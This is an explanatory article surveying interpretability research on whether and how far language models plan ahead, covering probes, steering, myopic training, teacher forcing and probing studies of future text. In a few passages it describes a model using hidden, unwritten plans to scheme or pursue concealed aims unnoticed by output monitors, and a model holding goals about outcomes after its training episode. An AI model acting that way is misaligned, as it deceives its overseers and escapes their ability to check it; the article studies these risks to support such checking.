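# Interpretability evidence on how far ahead language models plan

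## What planning ahead means inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it processes all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. This procedure does not require the model to determine in advance how a sentence, poem or computer program will end. Even so, its rhymes tend to fall in the right places, and its arguments often reach the conclusion that their opening lines set up. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have therefore tried to find out whether a model, while writing one token, already holds information about what comes much later, and whether it uses that information.

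A model may carry information about the end of its sentence that has no effect on any word it writes, so an experiment that finds this information does not by itself show that the model uses it. Knowing where in the network the information could be stored makes it easier to see what evidence would show that it is used.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back, so that, as Barez, Wu and colleagues set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that the layers below have written. With *h*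 for the residual stream as it enters a layer, the layer does this:

*h*′ = *h* + Attn(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

Attn stands for attention, which moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. A head gives a weight to its own position and to each one before it, then adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current residual stream. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block that transforms the contents of the current position only, unlike attention (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). After the last layer, the model projects the last position's vector onto a list of scores, one for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. *VISIT* (2023) writes out this step for GPT-2-type models. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and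 runs the model again.

Interpretability researchers call the vector at one position and one layer an activation. Attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so the activations at a given position depend only on the tokens up to that point and do not change as the text grows. The software can therefore store what later attention will need from them. Although the model writes one token at a time, whatever it computed at the end of a question remains available while it writes the answer, including the large part that never appeared in the text. A model with an unwritten plan must either keep it in these stored activations or work it out again at each step.

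The layers limit how information from earlier positions can reach later tokens. Attention in layer 20 reads what earlier positions held when they entered that layer, so information that an earlier position acquired only in layer 30 can reach later tokens only above layer 30. Only the token itself passes from the top layer back to the bottom. A transformer also uses a fixed amount of computation on each token, from which Kambhampati and colleagues, quoted by Maar, Paperno and colleagues in *What's the Plan?* (2026), concluded that such a system cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues accept that the general planning abilities of these models look weak, but reply that simpler, heuristic planning remains plausible, much as people who plan badly in general still plan ahead when they speak. That seems right, but it supports only a modest expectation, because holding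 a word ready for the end of a line demands far less than searching through many possible courses of action.

### Reading activations and changing them

An activation is only a list of numbers, and researchers need some way to learn what it stands for and whether it matters.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations. To look for a plan, they might record the activation at the last token of several thousand prompts, label each recording with a word the model went on to write, train the probe on most of the recordings and score it on the rest. Many probes are linear, meaning that they only take a weighted sum of the activations, so a high score indicates that the information is easy to extract. This evidence is correlational. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), citing earlier work in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that probes can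 pick up information the model never uses. A low score is weak evidence that the information is absent, since the model may store it in a form the probe cannot read. Barez and colleagues list several cases in which models represent things in ways that no direction in activation space describes well.

In steering, a researcher adds a chosen vector to an activation during generation and watches how the output changes. To build their vector, Maar and colleagues average the activation at one position, such as the end of a line of verse, over many lines that rhyme with *pain*, subtract the average over lines that rhyme with *sick*, and multiply the difference by 1.5. They then add the result to the residual stream at a single token while the model writes the next line. If the last word of that line changes in the predicted direction, this is causal evidence that the activation at the steered position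 influences the word. However, steering shows how the model uses information that a researcher has inserted, which is weaker evidence than showing that the model puts the same information there on its own. A vector that works may also not capture everything relevant. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that turns refusals on and off may be only one of several representations involved in refusal.

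Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from a run on a different input. Suppose two questions differ only in the animal they describe, and the answer to one is *owl* and to the other *horse*. A researcher saves the activation at the question mark in the *horse* run, copies it into the same position and layer of the *owl* run, and lets the model continue. If the model now answers *horse*, it was using the information in that activation. Like steering, patching gives causal evidence, but it is somewhat less artificial because the replacement comes from the model's own processing of a real input. The researcher can map where the relevant information sits by repeating the swap at every position and layer. However, a patch carries over every difference between the two runs at that spot, so the result is harder to interpret when the inputs are not closely matched.

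Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret, so researchers use transcoder features instead. A transcoder is an auxiliary network trained to reproduce the output of one of the model's MLP blocks from the same input, while using few of its own units at a time. In the notation of Hanna and Ameisen, it computes *z* = *f*(*W*enc *h* + *b*enc) and then approximates the block's output as *W*dec *z* + *b*dec. Most entries of *z* are zero on any given input, and each entry is a feature that should, if training went well, respond to one concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and at the vocabulary items whose scores it raises or lowers most. An active *owl* feature shows that something owl-related is present, which is the same kind of evidence a probe gives. The evidence becomes causal when researchers set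 the feature to zero, or multiply it, and the output changes accordingly.

Transcoders also let researchers trace which features feed which others and diagram how the model got from prompt to output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write to several layers. Maar and colleagues say that training one for a single model of modest size takes days on an expensive processor, which is why they prefer steering.

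### Forward and backward planning

Suppose a model is writing the sentence *The boy who broke the window owed his neighbour an apology*. It has reached *neighbour*, and its activations there already contain a representation of *apology*. Forward planning means that this early representation causes the later word. If a researcher suppresses it and puts a representation of *window* in its place, the sentence should end differently, perhaps with *a new window*. Backward planning means that the model also uses the representation to choose the words that lead up to the planned one. Here the only such word is *an*, and choosing between *a* and *an* requires some idea of what follows. If the model still wrote *an* with the representation suppressed, but finished with *explanation*, the researcher would have evidence that the representation caused *apology* but not that it caused *an*.

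Hanna and Ameisen define planning strictly, requiring both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, a representation present when the model has read *n* tokens causes a specific token or concept at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1 because *k* = 1 would be ordinary next-token prediction. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context in which the planned token fits. They use *The capital of Texas is Austin* to show how a model can fail the second requirement. The model may well represent *Austin* at the word *Texas*, and removing that representation may stop it from writing *Austin*. But it would have written *is* for any state, so the representation did not cause the word leading up to *Austin*.

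Maar and colleagues define forward planning more loosely, as the creation of representations that encode properties of later tokens, and mention causation only when defining successful planning. Under this definition, a good probe score could be enough to show forward planning, even if the model holds information about later tokens without using it. The strict definition is better because it keeps holding and using that information distinct.

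Evidence of planning should include backward planning, because a model could store a word and write it as soon as the grammar allowed, without the word having shaped anything before it. That would be closer to remembering than to planning. In one couplet, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the rhyme *rabbit* before starting the line that ends with it. This case drew the most attention to the subject because the representation also affected the rest of the line.

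The plans discussed here are ones the model has not written down. Maar and colleagues call planning implicit when the plan is part of the hidden activations and explicit when it is part of the output, as when a model lists its steps before carrying them out. Anyone can read an explicit plan, but the model may not follow it. Hanna and Ameisen consider implicit planning a safety risk because it could let a model scheme, or pursue a concealed aim, without alerting the people or programs that monitor its output.

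### A predictable future without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen argue against earlier papers that took successful decoding as a sign of planning, using the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on the activation at 6 could learn to predict that the model will print 16 five numbers later, and it could do the same for numbers much further off. But the model only needs to hold the current number and a rule for adding two. The probe in effect does the extrapolation, so its score measures how regular the sequence is.

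Ordinary prose often has this kind of regularity. A letter that opens with *Dear Sir or Madam* will very probably close with *Yours faithfully*, so a probe at the salutation could predict the closing formula several hundred tokens ahead, even if the model has no representation of the closing until it gets there. Instruction manuals, legal contracts and computer code have many similar patterns. A probe's success at long range, taken alone, may therefore reflect the type of text more than the model.

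The counting example also shows how a causal experiment can mislead. If a researcher alters the activation at 6 so that the model treats it as 7, the next four outputs become 9, 11, 13 and 15, and the fifth changes from 16 to 17. The altered activation predictably changes a distant output, but only by changing each number before it. The model still has no plan under the strict definition, which requires a representation of the later output itself. One way to check is to force the original tokens, 8, 10, 12 and 14, back into the text after the intervention. A model that only reads the latest number and adds two will then return to 16. If the altered activation held a plan that later steps use directly, its effect should persist, at least in part.

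### Tokens, steps and events after the task

How far ahead a model plans depends on the unit used to measure the distance. Within a text, the natural unit is the token, and the distance is the number of tokens from the position of the representation to the word it causes. In the broken-window sentence, that distance is two or three tokens.

For an agent, a model that acts through tools, it makes more sense to measure how far ahead it plans in steps than in tokens. An agent repairing a program might read a file, run the tests, edit a function and run the tests again. Each step can take hundreds of tokens, many of them written by the tools, and the results may disrupt whatever the model had planned. An intention to update the documentation once the tests pass would have to persist through all these steps, or the model would have to form it again from the text.

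A planning horizon can also extend to events after the task is over and scored, such as a customer installing the repaired program next month or the developer retraining the model next year. The distance to such events cannot be converted into tokens or steps. A model that writes *the lease runs out in 2090* represents an event decades away without thereby planning anything. An agent that adds one line to schedule a job for next month takes a single step whose effect comes well after its task ends. Any formal measure of a planning horizon therefore needs a stated unit.

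A planning horizon in any of these units is also different from a task-completion time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

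Training scores a model's behaviour over a limited stretch of activity, called an episode. A developer may hope that the model has learned to act without regard to anything that happens after the episode, but watching it work may not be enough to check this. A model with a goal about later outcomes could do the assigned task just as well as one without, if doing the task well also served that goal. Knowing how many steps ahead the model plans would not settle the question either, because a model could plan two hundred steps ahead with no aim beyond the last of them, or plan hardly at all and still make a single choice based on some later outcome.

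Finding that a model represents such an outcome is not by itself a reason for alarm. An agent that writes software for release needs to represent the people who will use it in order to write it well. The person checking needs to know whether the representation changes what the agent does, and whether the task called for that change. A probe can help find the representation, but only an intervention can show that it affects the agent's actions, and the second question still requires someone's judgment.

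## Why training on the next word could produce planning

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of existing text. This training does not separately reward the model for preparing the end of a sentence, so it is not obvious why a model would learn to do so. The way training assigns credit for a correct prediction partly explains it.

### How later tokens shape earlier activations

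The loss at each position in a training passage is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that follows, so a lower loss means a better prediction. The training software computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the total loss, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

In the sentence about the broken window, the model predicts *apology* by attending to earlier positions, including *window*. The loss on *apology* therefore depends partly on what the model computed at *window*, and the gradient passes back through attention to that computation. If representing damage at *window* makes *apology* easier to predict five words later, training strengthens the weights that produce this representation, even if the representation doesn't help predict the next word, *owed*.

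Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out by imagining that each position *i* has its own copy of the weights, θᵢ. With ℓⱼ for the loss at position *j*, the gradient of the total loss is the sum of

∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ

over all pairs of positions with *j* ≥ *i*. The terms with *j* = *i* improve each position's own prediction. Those with *j* > *i* adjust the computation at one position for the benefit of a later one. When Wu and colleagues measured both parts in Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million weights, the part for the immediate prediction was consistently larger.

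### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

By 2024, researchers knew they could partly predict later tokens from a model's activations. Wu and colleagues proposed two explanations. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes information that is useless at the current position but will help at later ones. Under *breadcrumbs*, the information most useful for the current prediction also happens to help later ones, so the model prepares for them without any training pressure to do so.

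To separate the two, they used *myopic training*. Attention still reads earlier activations, but the software treats them as fixed numbers when it computes the gradient, which removes every term with *j* > *i*. A myopic model can use whatever earlier positions contain, but training never adjusts those positions to help later ones. The myopia gap, which is how much higher the myopic model's loss is than an ordinary model's, measures how much pre-caching contributes.

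They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position the model receives a random number *x* and a switch that is on with probability *p*. The model must output *x* if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10*x*) over the ten previous numbers if it is on. A two-layer transformer has little capacity to compute ten sines at once, so it does better to compute each sine when the number arrives and add them up when needed. The ordinary models learned to do this even at *p* = 0.01, where a given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed. Their loss, divided by *p*, was 0.096 at that setting and at most 0.016 at the higher ones. On the same measure, the myopic models' loss was between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero gives 1.26.

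The difference was small on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability on average. A third model, which could not read earlier positions, had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do with language.

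The gap grew with model size in the Pythia family, from 70 million weights to 2.8 billion. This agrees with Hanna and Ameisen's finding, from a different method, that planning grows with model size. However, Wu and colleagues started the Pythia runs from models that had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap may reflect how much each model had to relearn. Even the largest of these Pythia models is small by current standards.

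Wu and colleagues found a clearer result in arithmetic. They trained models to multiply numbers padded with zeros, which add positions but no information. For two five-digit numbers padded to ten digits, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time. The myopic model was right 39% of the time without padding and 5% with it. The ordinary model had apparently learned to do useful computation while processing the zeros, which myopic training does not reward.

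### What the myopia gap leaves out

The myopia gap is an imperfect measure of planning, because a model can pre-cache information that is not about any later output. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained small transformers to find which token had most often followed the token A. A model can solve this by recording at each position whether the previous token was A, and looking up those records later. The records are about the past, but myopic models could not learn the task, because the record made at a position does not help with the prediction at that position.

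A model can also learn to plan under myopic training. If it represents *apology* at the token *neighbour*, it can immediately use that representation to choose *an* over *a*, so the loss on the next token rewards the representation. Under Wu and colleagues' scheme, this would count as breadcrumbs, although it could meet Hanna and Ameisen's strict definition of planning. A small myopia gap is therefore weak evidence against this kind of planning.

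Rofin and colleagues identified a third route, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so the model may carry out a computation that helps at some positions even where it has no use. They tested this on a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes were most accurate on the squares that affected the next legal moves, but they also recovered the irrelevant squares better than chance. Tracing the gradients through training showed that both pre-caching and circuit sharing had helped the model learn the irrelevant squares.

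For very small models trained on children's stories, Rofin and colleagues measured a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. That gap is several times the one Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2, so it must depend on more than model size. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations still did about as well on the myopic models as on the ordinary ones.

Rofin and colleagues then examined Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google. For each feature, they compared how much removing it affected the next prediction with how much it affected all later ones. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead, and checked which features the maps relied on. The maps relied less on features that mainly affected later predictions than on features that affected the next one. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence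 about why upcoming tokens can be predicted from the model's internal state in ordinary text, but it could miss a small number of planning features active only in verse or code, because these would barely change a correlation taken over all features.

### Why a good predictor carries information about the future

There is a separate argument that future text should be readable from a model's internal state even if the model never plans. Suppose a source repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a fresh random bit, and an observer starts reading at an unknown point. After *01*, the next token must be the random bit. After *10*, it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next token is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the token after it is certainly 0 after *01* and is 1 with probability 3/4 after *10*. An observer who treated the two cases as the same would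 predict the next token just as well but would predict the following one worse, unless it reread the text.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use this example to introduce *belief states*. A belief state η is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state the source could be in. After a token *x*, an ideal observer updates it to

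η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where each entry of the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the source, starting from one hidden state, prints *x* and moves to another. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, gives the total that makes the new probabilities add up to one. A belief state implies a probability for every possible continuation, however long.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on small artificial sources and used linear regression to look for these belief states in the residual stream. One source had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same next-token probabilities. The model represented such states differently, although it didn't need to distinguish them to predict the next token. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the true belief states (*R*² = 0.95) but poorly matched distances between next-token probabilities (*R*² = 0.31).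 The information was spread over several layers, none of which contained all of it.

The sources had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the models used the representations to update their predictions. The case for the theory is also stronger for recurrent networks, which must carry everything forward in one running state. A transformer can look back at earlier positions, so for transformers Shai and colleagues offer the claim as a hypothesis that their results support. The theory still gives a reason to expect any probe for future text to have some success.

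Predicting text written by people who plan may be hard to separate from planning. A model predicts a poem more accurately if it infers which rhyme the poet is heading for. When the same model writes a poem, that inference could serve as the model's own plan.

### Teacher forcing

Ordinary training also weakens the need to plan. In this method, called teacher forcing, the model predicts the tenth word of a sentence from the nine words before it in the training text, even if it would have written different ones. When it has to predict *apology*, for example, it has already received *owed his neighbour an*, which leaves few candidates.

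Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, use a path-finding task to show how much planning next-token prediction can require. Several paths lead from a start node, and the model must write the one that ends at a given goal. Suppose the start is 5, the goal is 4, and the paths are 5→8→2→9 and 5→3→7→4. The prompt lists the individual steps in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and the correct answer is 5, 3, 7, 4. The easy method is to work backwards from the goal. Only 7 leads to 4, only 3 leads to 7, and only 5 leads to 3. Since the answer has to run forwards, the model must work through these steps before it writes the 3.

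Teacher forcing gives the model a shortcut. When the model learns to predict 7, it can already see the correct 3, so it only needs to find the step that begins with 3. It can get from 7 to 4 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, its loss on 7 and 4 is close to zero, so these tokens contribute almost no gradient to earlier computations. The model must then learn the whole backward search from the loss on 3, and a search with even one wrong step doesn't lower that loss. If each of *l* steps has |*C*| candidate operations, there are about |*C*|ˡ combinations to search.

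The trained models, two transformers and a network of a different design called Mamba, fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they did no better than picking one of the paths at random. Given a randomly chosen first node, they followed its path almost without error, even when it didn't lead to the goal, except on graphs with many paths. The same models learned the task when the answer ran from goal to start, so they could do the lookups. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) likewise notes that models of this type can express a solution, so the difficulty is in learning it.

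Bachmann and Nagarajan also hid the correct answer during training by replacing it with uninformative tokens. Most models then failed to fit even the training data. On some of the easier graphs, however, models solved the task, and they learned the nodes nearest the goal first. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that teacher forcing causes similar problems in story-writing, where an author may need to decide on a character's backstory before writing the conflict that precedes it in the story. They did not test this, and the path task is an extreme case because each word reveals the next so completely.

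### Predicting several tokens at once

One remedy is multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict the next *k* tokens from each position. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the network a separate output for each of the *k* tokens during training. Only the first output is used to generate text, so any improvement must come from what training did to the rest of the network.

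On graphs with two paths of five nodes, ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy, while multi-token training with *k* = 2 reached 100% after half a million examples. Removing the shortcut does not fully explain this improvement. Huang and colleagues also used graphs that branch at every node, where the previous node no longer reveals the next one. Ordinary training began to work on these graphs, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% with *k* = 7. On Countdown, in which the model must find a sum that reaches a target number, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

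Their explanation comes from a two-layer model and paths of three nodes. The extra output has to predict the goal and reads directly from the first layer, so that layer gets its own training signal to attend to the goal. The second layer can then learn to look up the node before the goal. Under ordinary training, the signals for the two layers are mixed, and the model never learns this backward search. Huang and colleagues saw similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on graphs with five paths.

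Other results are less favourable to multi-token prediction. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models trained with it failed on graphs with five paths of length five, while models trained to predict the order in which upcoming tokens appear solved them. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that models trained with an objective designed to produce belief states solved close to 100% of path problems of every shape tried. In a separate experiment on modelling stories, multi-token prediction made models worse at predicting the next token. A special objective is not always necessary, since *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models carry information about later tokens under both kinds of training when the task demands it.

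### Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs

Many current models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. This plausibly increases the pressure to plan. In the path task, the input no longer includes the correct first node. A model that guesses this node and follows the path from there will often reach the wrong goal and get no reward, so training can penalise the first choice based on where it led.

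But the model can also respond by writing longer outputs. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained transformers to decide whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Adding reinforcement learning improved performance rapidly, and the outputs grew longer. A model that writes out its intermediate steps needs to hold fewer of them in its activations, so reinforcement learning could increase explicit planning while leaving implicit planning unchanged or reducing it.

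*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) uses a mathematical model of path-finding to compare reinforcement learning with further training on correct answers. Like the work on bit strings, it examines whether the model solves the task, which cannot show where the planning happens. A direct test would change one model's activations in the same way before and after reinforcement learning, on prompts it must answer without writing any steps, and compare how far ahead those changes still affect the output.

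## Reading future text from present activations

Much of the evidence that language models hold information about later text comes from probes. A linear probe reads the activation *h*(*i*, *l*) at position *i* and layer *l*. To predict the token *k* positions further on, it computes

*q* = softmax(*W* *h*(*i*, *l*) + *b*)

where *q* lists a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to raise the probability of the token that appeared at position *i* + *k*, and leaves the language model unchanged. The target can also be a property of the whole response *y*. The researcher then chooses a rule *g*, such as counting the tokens, and trains the probe to predict *g*(*y*) from an activation recorded before the model has written anything.

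A probe's score on held-out texts can only be interpreted by comparing it with a baseline. Suppose a probe correctly predicts the token eight positions ahead 5% of the time. If guessing *the* every time does equally well, the activation has contributed nothing. A baseline that uses only token frequencies is easy to beat, because the text so far usually gives better clues. A probe can beat that baseline and still do no better than someone who has read the prompt.

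### The next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single activation contains information about tokens beyond the next one. They used GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights and 28 layers. GPT-J continues *Madison Square Garden is located in* with *New York City*, and they wanted to know whether they could already recover *York* from the activation at *in*.

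They tried two linear maps. One predicted the later token directly, and the other predicted the last-layer activation at the later position, which GPT-J's output step then turned into a token. They also copied the activation into a GPT-J run on an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model continued as it had in the original text. The prompt was either a stock phrase, such as a request to hear more about something, or a "learned prompt" of ten vectors that they had trained for this task. They trained the linear maps on 100,000 positions and the learned prompt on 10,000, and tested all the methods on another 1,000.

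The learned prompt was the most accurate method, predicting the token two positions ahead correctly more than 48% of the time at the middle layers, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from the frequencies of token pairs. At layer 14, the direct linear map was right 26.5% of the time when the last token read had fewer than four characters and 23.9% when it was longer, compared with 21.8% and 18.0% for the stock phrases. Accuracy was not confined to long names, where one token nearly dictates the rest. On named entities, the best method was right 44%, 42% and 37% of the time at two, three and four tokens ahead.

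The 48% figure probably overstates what the activation contains. When Pal and colleagues tested the copied activations at these distances, they also gave the model the real tokens in between, so it predicted *York* after reading *New*. The ten trained vectors may have improved its predictions regardless of the activation, and a run with an unrelated activation would have tested this. They also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which selects for predictable text. Accuracy two tokens ahead was 26% where the model was less than 30% confident of its next token and 95% where it was more than 90% confident. The linear maps, which receive only the activation, beat the token-pair baseline by just a few points.

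Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked further ahead in ordinary text. They sampled 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large, varied collection of documents, had three models continue them, and trained linear probes on 1,000 of the continuations. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily as the distance *k* grew. At *k* = 8, accuracy at every layer of all three models matched that of a baseline that used only token frequencies.

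Ma and Rui ran this test as a control for their probes on rhyming couplets, which did far better at a similar distance. The result suggests that a model writing ordinary prose does not encode the exact word it will write eight tokens later, at least not in a form that a linear probe can find at one position. But the probes were trained on only 1,000 passages and had to choose among the model's whole vocabulary, so they could have missed information about rarer words.

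Coarser properties of the text remain predictable for longer. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports probes that predict the types of upcoming events in a story, such as a social event or a change in the state of the world. For the next event, the probes' average precision was between 0.64 and 0.75 in four models, 0.19 to 0.28 above always guessing the base rates. The probes still beat the base rates at least four events ahead in every model, and nine events ahead in two of them, though only 5 to 12 stories remained in the test at the longest distances. Beating the base rates does not show that the model has settled on its plot, because base rates don't depend on the story so far, and a reader who knows that two characters have quarrelled can also guess that a social event is coming.

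### The next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct a whole paragraph before a model had written it. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, at the break between two paragraphs and decoded them in two ways.

Continuation ParaScope needs no training. It gives a fresh copy of the model an almost empty prompt, replaces the activations at the paragraph break with the recorded ones at every layer, and lets the copy write up to 128 tokens. TAE ParaScope uses SONAR, a separate system that compresses a text into a vector of 1,024 numbers and can turn the vector back into text. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a linear map from the recorded activations to the SONAR vector of the coming paragraph, with data from a collection of about ten million paragraphs the model had written.

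For comparison, the model also wrote from a blank prompt, with or without the first few tokens of the real paragraph. Each score is the cosine similarity between the vectors that a text-embedding model produces for the generated text and the original. The blank prompt scored 0.20, and adding the first five real tokens raised this to 0.50. Continuation ParaScope scored 0.43 and TAE ParaScope 0.55. When the model wrote the paragraph again with all the preceding text available, it scored 0.82.

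Pochinkov and colleagues also had another language model grade the texts for subject and detail. TAE ParaScope produced a text on a related subject, or a closer match, 76% of the time, compared with 43% for Continuation ParaScope and 51% for the blank prompt with ten real tokens. Continuation ParaScope did better than TAE ParaScope on details, reproducing some supporting facts in 15% of cases compared with 3%. The blank prompt with only five real tokens did so in 17%.

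They conclude that the activations are about as informative as five or more tokens of the coming paragraph. This comparison favors the activations, because the versions with a blank prompt lacked the original request, which specified a kind of document, a title and some topics to cover. An activation that carried only the document's subject would produce many of the subject matches, even if it held nothing specific to the next paragraph. The matching details are harder to explain this way, but there are few of them. A fairer baseline would give the model the request and ask it for a paragraph.

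The method recovered less at longer range. Pochinkov and colleagues used it to decode an outline of the whole document from the activations at the end of the request. The outline's subject matched the real one at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% of the outlines shared even minimal detail with the real outline. The researchers suggest that a model of this size either doesn't plan whole documents or stores the plan in a form a linear map can't decode.

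They also examined when information about the next paragraph appears, using Gemma 2 9B and 20 pairs of topics. Text decoded from the activations had a similarity to the second paragraph of 0.12 in the ten or so tokens before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break, and 0.65 just after it. They call the model relatively myopic. But if the prompt already names both topics, the model doesn't need to carry the second one through the first paragraph, because attention can retrieve it from the prompt at the break. A decoder that reads one position at a time cannot detect information that the model could still retrieve from other positions.

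### The whole response

*Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) made the broadest claim, that a model plans parts of its entire response as soon as it has read the prompt. The paper supported this with probes for six properties.

| Property | What the model had to do | What the probe had to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Follow a general instruction | The number of tokens |
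| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | The number of steps |
| Character choice | Continue a story with a new animal | Which of four animals |
| Multiple-choice answer | Give a reason, then an answer | Which of five options |
| Answer confidence | Answer a difficult multiple-choice question | Whether the answer is correct |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a claim, then take a position | Whether the position is correct |

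Dong and colleagues tested four open models with seven or eight billion weights, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. The researchers trained them on 60% of the data, used 20% to choose the best model layer and probe size, and reported scores on the remaining 20%.

The predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones in the tuned models and more weakly in the base models. On the other four properties, the probes beat random guessing in both versions. Probes trained on one dataset also had some success on another of the same kind, such as a harder collection of maths problems. Within each model family, the probes scored better on larger models.

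The probes did not always work from the prompt alone. Dong and colleagues enlarged their data by cutting responses off a few tokens before the key information and recording the activations there, and they describe dividing these extra examples among the training, validation and test sets. One of their sample stories introduces "a chatty parrot", so a probe that reads the activation just before *parrot* can use the word *chatty*, which was not in the prompt. When they probed at different points in the response, accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end, so the activations before the first word of the response do seem to carry much of the information.

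Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates barely correlated with the real lengths, and the tuned models did only slightly better. The researchers infer that the models encode more about their responses than they can report. But the comparison is uneven, because the probe was trained on a large set of that model's answers labeled by length, while the model had at most a few examples.

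A probe's success at predicting response length does not by itself show that the model has decided on a length. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on making models obey length limits, treats a high correlation at the first generated token as a sign that the model has "implicitly decided on the response length before generation commences". Evidence from later in the response does not fit this well. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to estimate how many tokens remained, using seven datasets and models with seven to eight billion weights. Estimates made during the response were better than those made at the end of the prompt. When a model wrote *Wait* and began to correct itself, the predicted length rose by more than 70 tokens on average, whereas it normally fell slightly from one token to the next. *OUTLETS* (2026), a paper on scheduling requests on shared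 hardware, makes the related point that a prediction from the prompt alone cannot take account of how the response develops.

Merzouk and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B with the direction their probe had found. On maths problems, adding the direction made the model's answers longer, and subtracting it made them shorter. This is causal evidence, which the other length probes lack. The model might still have no target length, since adding the direction could make it less likely to end its answer at every step.

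### What the prompt already gives away

Dong and colleagues count any non-trivial prediction as response planning, and Pochinkov and colleagues define planning by whether future content can be decoded. Unlike the strict definition, neither requires the model to use the information. They also don't specify where the information comes from.

Dong and colleagues had their models pick the most probable token at every step, so the prompt determined the whole response. Running the model on the prompt would therefore predict every property of the response perfectly. The activation at the end of the prompt is computed from the prompt, so it cannot contain any information about the response that the prompt lacks. A probe can show that the model has already done some of the computation needed to predict a property of the response, so that a simple classifier can finish the prediction from the activation.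 To establish this, the researcher must check how well an equally simple classifier does with the words of the prompt.

This matters most for properties that depend heavily on the question. Almost any model will give a longer answer to a request for an essay on the oceans than to a request for the capital of France, and hard questions get more wrong answers than easy ones. A probe could predict both length and correctness by recognising the type of question. For their classification tasks, Dong and colleagues compared the probes with random guessing, which does not rule this out.

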